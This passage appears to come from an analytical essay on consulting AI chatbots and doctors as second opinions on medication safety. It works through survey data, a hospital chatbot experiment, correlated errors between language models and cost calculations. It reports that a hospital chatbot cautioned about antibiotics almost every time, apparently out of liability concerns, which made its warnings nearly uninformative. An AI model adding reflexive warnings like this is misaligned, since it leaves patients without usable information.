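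However, the patient may not have a view of her own. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, argues that laypeople are easier to sway because they can seldom check medical advice. This is compatible with people clinging to opinions they already hold, since those without an opinion tend to accept the advice they are given. People who overvalue their own opinion also don't necessarily overvalue their first doctor's, and patients who seek a second opinion often follow it. *Improving quality of care for cancer patients through oncological second opinions* found that almost 75% of 584 patients did so fully and another 10% in part.

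The greater danger is that the patient hopes for a particular answer and keeps asking until she gets it. A second doctor costs time and money, which limits this, whereas another chatbot takes a minute. Suppose the two tablets are dangerous together, and each advisor she might ask has an independent 10% chance of wrongly calling them safe. If she stops at the first "safe", the chance that she will be wrongly reassured after *n* advisors is

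1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 10% for one, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Every advisor in this example is 90% accurate, and she ends up misled because of her rule for stopping. If she decides beforehand to ask exactly two, and to take the tablet tonight only if both call it safe, the chance falls to 1%.

### Asking an AI and a doctor

Many people already consult both an AI and a doctor. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 Americans in late 2025. Among recent users of AI for health information, 59% had used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56% had done so afterwards. But 14% had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them, even though only 4% of users strongly trusted its accuracy. In a smaller survey by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 58% of people who had asked an AI about their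 physical health later followed up with a doctor, and the others may have had only the AI's opinion.

The best evidence on what happens when patients bring an AI's advice to a doctor comes from an experiment covering over 10,000 visits at a large public hospital in China. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly gave some patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. Only 17% of them used it, but access still cut the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. The estimated effects were about five times larger among patients who used the chatbot.

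The changes matched the chatbot's advice. When it mentioned antibiotics, it added a caution 88% of the time, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability, since a company is more likely to be blamed for a harmful drug than for an unnecessary test. This is a plausible interpretation, but they did not test it by varying the chatbot's instructions.

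A caution that an advisor adds nearly every time gives the patient almost no information about her own tablets. Even if the chatbot warned about every truly dangerous antibiotic, a warning would be only 1.14 times as likely for one of those as for antibiotics in general (1 / 0.876). Before she treats a warning as disagreement with her doctor, the patient should therefore check whether the advisor also says "ask your doctor first" about harmless drugs.

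It is unclear whether the Chinese patients were better off. Doctors may have been prescribing too many antibiotics, or the chatbot may have put patients off drugs they needed. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but that result was only marginally significant. The share of surveyed patients who intended to follow all of the doctor's advice fell from 90% to 84.5%. Hospital records showed no difference in how many bought their medicines or completed their tests, so some patients may have reported doubts without acting on them.

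*AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which 135 American adults had a short therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. An AI assistant then agreed or disagreed with Dr. Alex's recommendation. Agreement made the recommendation more credible, while disagreement made participants see more medical uncertainty and think the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike. It is reasonable to feel less certain after a disagreement, but the disagreement was not evidence that the doctor was lazy.

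In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, 123 patients at a German hospital gave recommendations from a language model alone a median confidence rating of 2, compared with 5 for doctors, with or without AI. People's willingness to seek a second opinion on an AI's advice depends heavily on the question. In *But it sounded confident*, between 50% and 89% of participants, depending on the scenario, agreed that they would seek one after reading a chatbot's medical advice with a disclaimer, compared with between 41% and 89% without one. The overlap suggests that the situation mattered more than the disclaimer, but the comparison is rough because the scenarios with and without disclaimers were different.

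The order in which the patient asks also matters. If she tells the pharmacist "the AI says they're fine", he may check less carefully. A biased AI misled the clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, and in the Chinese hospital the chatbot's effects were concentrated among doctors who welcomed patients' own research. She should get the pharmacist's answer before showing him the AI's. Her question to the AI shouldn't suggest an answer either. In Freethink's *Second opinions in the age of ChatGPT*, the physician Adam Rodman recommends giving an AI the important facts without leading it to a conclusion.

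### When two advisors make the same mistakes

Scientific American reports that researchers suggest asking a different AI model for a second opinion. This helps less if both models get the same questions wrong.

Suppose Advisors A and B are each wrong about 10% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether two drugs are safe together. If their errors are independent, B is wrong on 10% of the questions that A gets wrong. If their errors largely coincide, B might be wrong on 80% of them. Out of 1,000 questions:

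| | Independent errors | Errors that largely coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 880 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 80 |
| They disagree | 180 | 40 |
| Chance that both are wrong when they agree | 10/820 = 1.2% | 80/960 = 8.3% |

One advisor alone leaves the patient with a 10% chance of a wrong answer. Agreement from an independent second advisor cuts this to 1.2%, but agreement from one that makes mostly the same mistakes cuts it only to 8.3%. In general, if *c* is the chance that B is wrong when A is wrong, the chance that both are wrong when they agree is

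0.1*c* / (0.8 + 0.2*c*).

With *c* at 0.5 it is 5.6%, and with *c* at 1 the second advisor adds nothing.

The patient can't work out *c* from how often A and B disagree. In the right-hand column they disagree on 4% of questions, but two independent advisors that were each wrong only 2% of the time would disagree about as often (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). Rare disagreement can mean that both are excellent or that both make the same mistakes, and the patient would need the correct answers to tell which.

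In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the responses of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with known answers and three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models built on the same base. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

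The 60% cannot go into the table as *c*. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas *c* is how often the second is wrong when the first is. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so their measure would be 100% for any pair of advisors. Their result still makes independent errors implausible, because models that favour the same wrong option have probably learned the same mistaken association, which would also make them fail on the same questions.

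More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Today's models are far better than those in the study, so their errors may now be even more similar. But the study covered exam questions, and newer products often look things up before answering, which may have made their errors less similar. Two advisors that consult the same drug database would share its gaps, but would no longer depend on what each had memorised.

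Advisors A and B may make the same errors even though one is certified and the other has open weights. The company behind Advisor A may have built it on the same open model as Advisor B, and the patient would not know. Outsiders could measure how much the errors overlap by asking both advisors the same questions and publishing the results for each question. Overall scores are not enough, because two scores of 90% are consistent with either column of the table.

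Asking one advisor to check the other's answer has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It also underrated more accurate models because it could not recognise right answers to questions it got wrong.

Adding advisors does not solve the problem either. In a simulation of hiring, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to a randomly chosen model. If the rankings had been independent, fewer than 1% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have been rejected by all 20 firms, but about 20% were. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, so the overlap is not purely shared error, but the models' judgements were clearly not independent.

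### When a second opinion is worth its cost

Careful second opinions from doctors are expensive. Those in the study by Schulmeyer and colleagues took a median of 225 minutes each. Access is also unequal. *Obtaining a second opinion is a neglected source of health care inequalities* (Benbassat, 2019) notes that doctors are less likely to mention second opinions to old and poorly educated patients. AI advisors could narrow that gap because they cost little, though in the Chinese hospital the patients who used the chatbot were disproportionately young, male and employed.

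The main drawback for the patient may be false confidence. Suppose each advisor is wrong 10% of the time and the earlier prices apply ($5 for Advisor A, nothing for B, $20 for waiting). She can act on B's answer alone, or she can ask both, act if they agree, and wait if they don't.

| Loss from following a wrong answer | Ask B alone | Ask both, independent errors | Ask both, errors that largely coincide | Wait |
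|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5 | $9 | $10 | $20 |
| $500 | $50 | $14 | $46 | $20 |
| $5,000 | $500 | $59 | $406 | $20 |

The $14 in the middle row is the sum of the $5 fee, a 1% chance of losing $500 and the cost of an 18% chance of having to wait. If the advisors' errors are independent, asking both is the cheapest choice when a wrong answer would cost between about $96 and $1,140. Below that range the second answer isn't worth $5, and above it she should wait for a person.

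The second advisor's price matters less than whether it makes different errors from the first. If their errors largely coincide, asking both is never the cheapest choice at these prices. She should ask B alone when a wrong answer would cost less than $200, and wait when it would cost more. If A were also free, asking both would be best only when a wrong answer would cost between about $40 and $240.

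The leaflet in the medicine box, an interaction checker that looks drugs up in a table, and a pharmacist with a reference work can all be wrong, but for different reasons than a language model, such as an outdated entry or a tired pharmacist. The patient will therefore usually learn more from checking Advisor B against the leaflet than against Advisor A, for the same reason that endorsers who rely on different methods add more than those who share one.

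When waiting overnight is dangerous, as in the antibiotic example, a second AI answer is better than none. A night pharmacy or medical helpline would be better still, because the person there can ask about her kidneys.

### When A and B disagree

A German doctor interviewed for *Physicians' Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* said that "in the end, the patient cannot judge who is right". A second opinion is still most useful when it disagrees with the first, because the disagreement shows which questions need a better source. If A and B made errors independently, 90% of B's mistakes would show up as disagreements with A, but only 20% would if their errors largely coincided.

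She should first check that both advisors had the same facts. If she told A about her kidney disease and forgot to tell B, the answers may differ for that reason alone, and she can ask B again with all the facts. She should not tell B what A answered, because B may lean towards it.

If they still disagree, the tone of the answers won't tell her which is right. If the two advisors are equally accurate and make each kind of mistake equally often, their answers cancel out, and she knows only what she knew before asking. A known difference in accuracy helps less than one might expect. If A is wrong 5% of the time and B 10%, with independent errors, then in a disagreement A is right with probability

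(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 68%.

When two advisors disagree, even one known to make half as many mistakes as the other would be wrong about a third of the time. A third AI model could break the tie, but if it shares one advisor's errors, it will agree with that advisor when that advisor is wrong.

Since the answers can't settle the matter, she has to compare the two possible mistakes. If one advisor says the tablets could cause serious bleeding and the other says they are safe, she should wait and ask the pharmacist, because skipping the new tablet for one night usually does little harm. If both call the combination safe but disagree about whether to take the tablets with food, she loses nothing by following the more cautious advice. If missing the dose is dangerous, she should call a helpline tonight and read out both answers after the person on the line has given their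 own.
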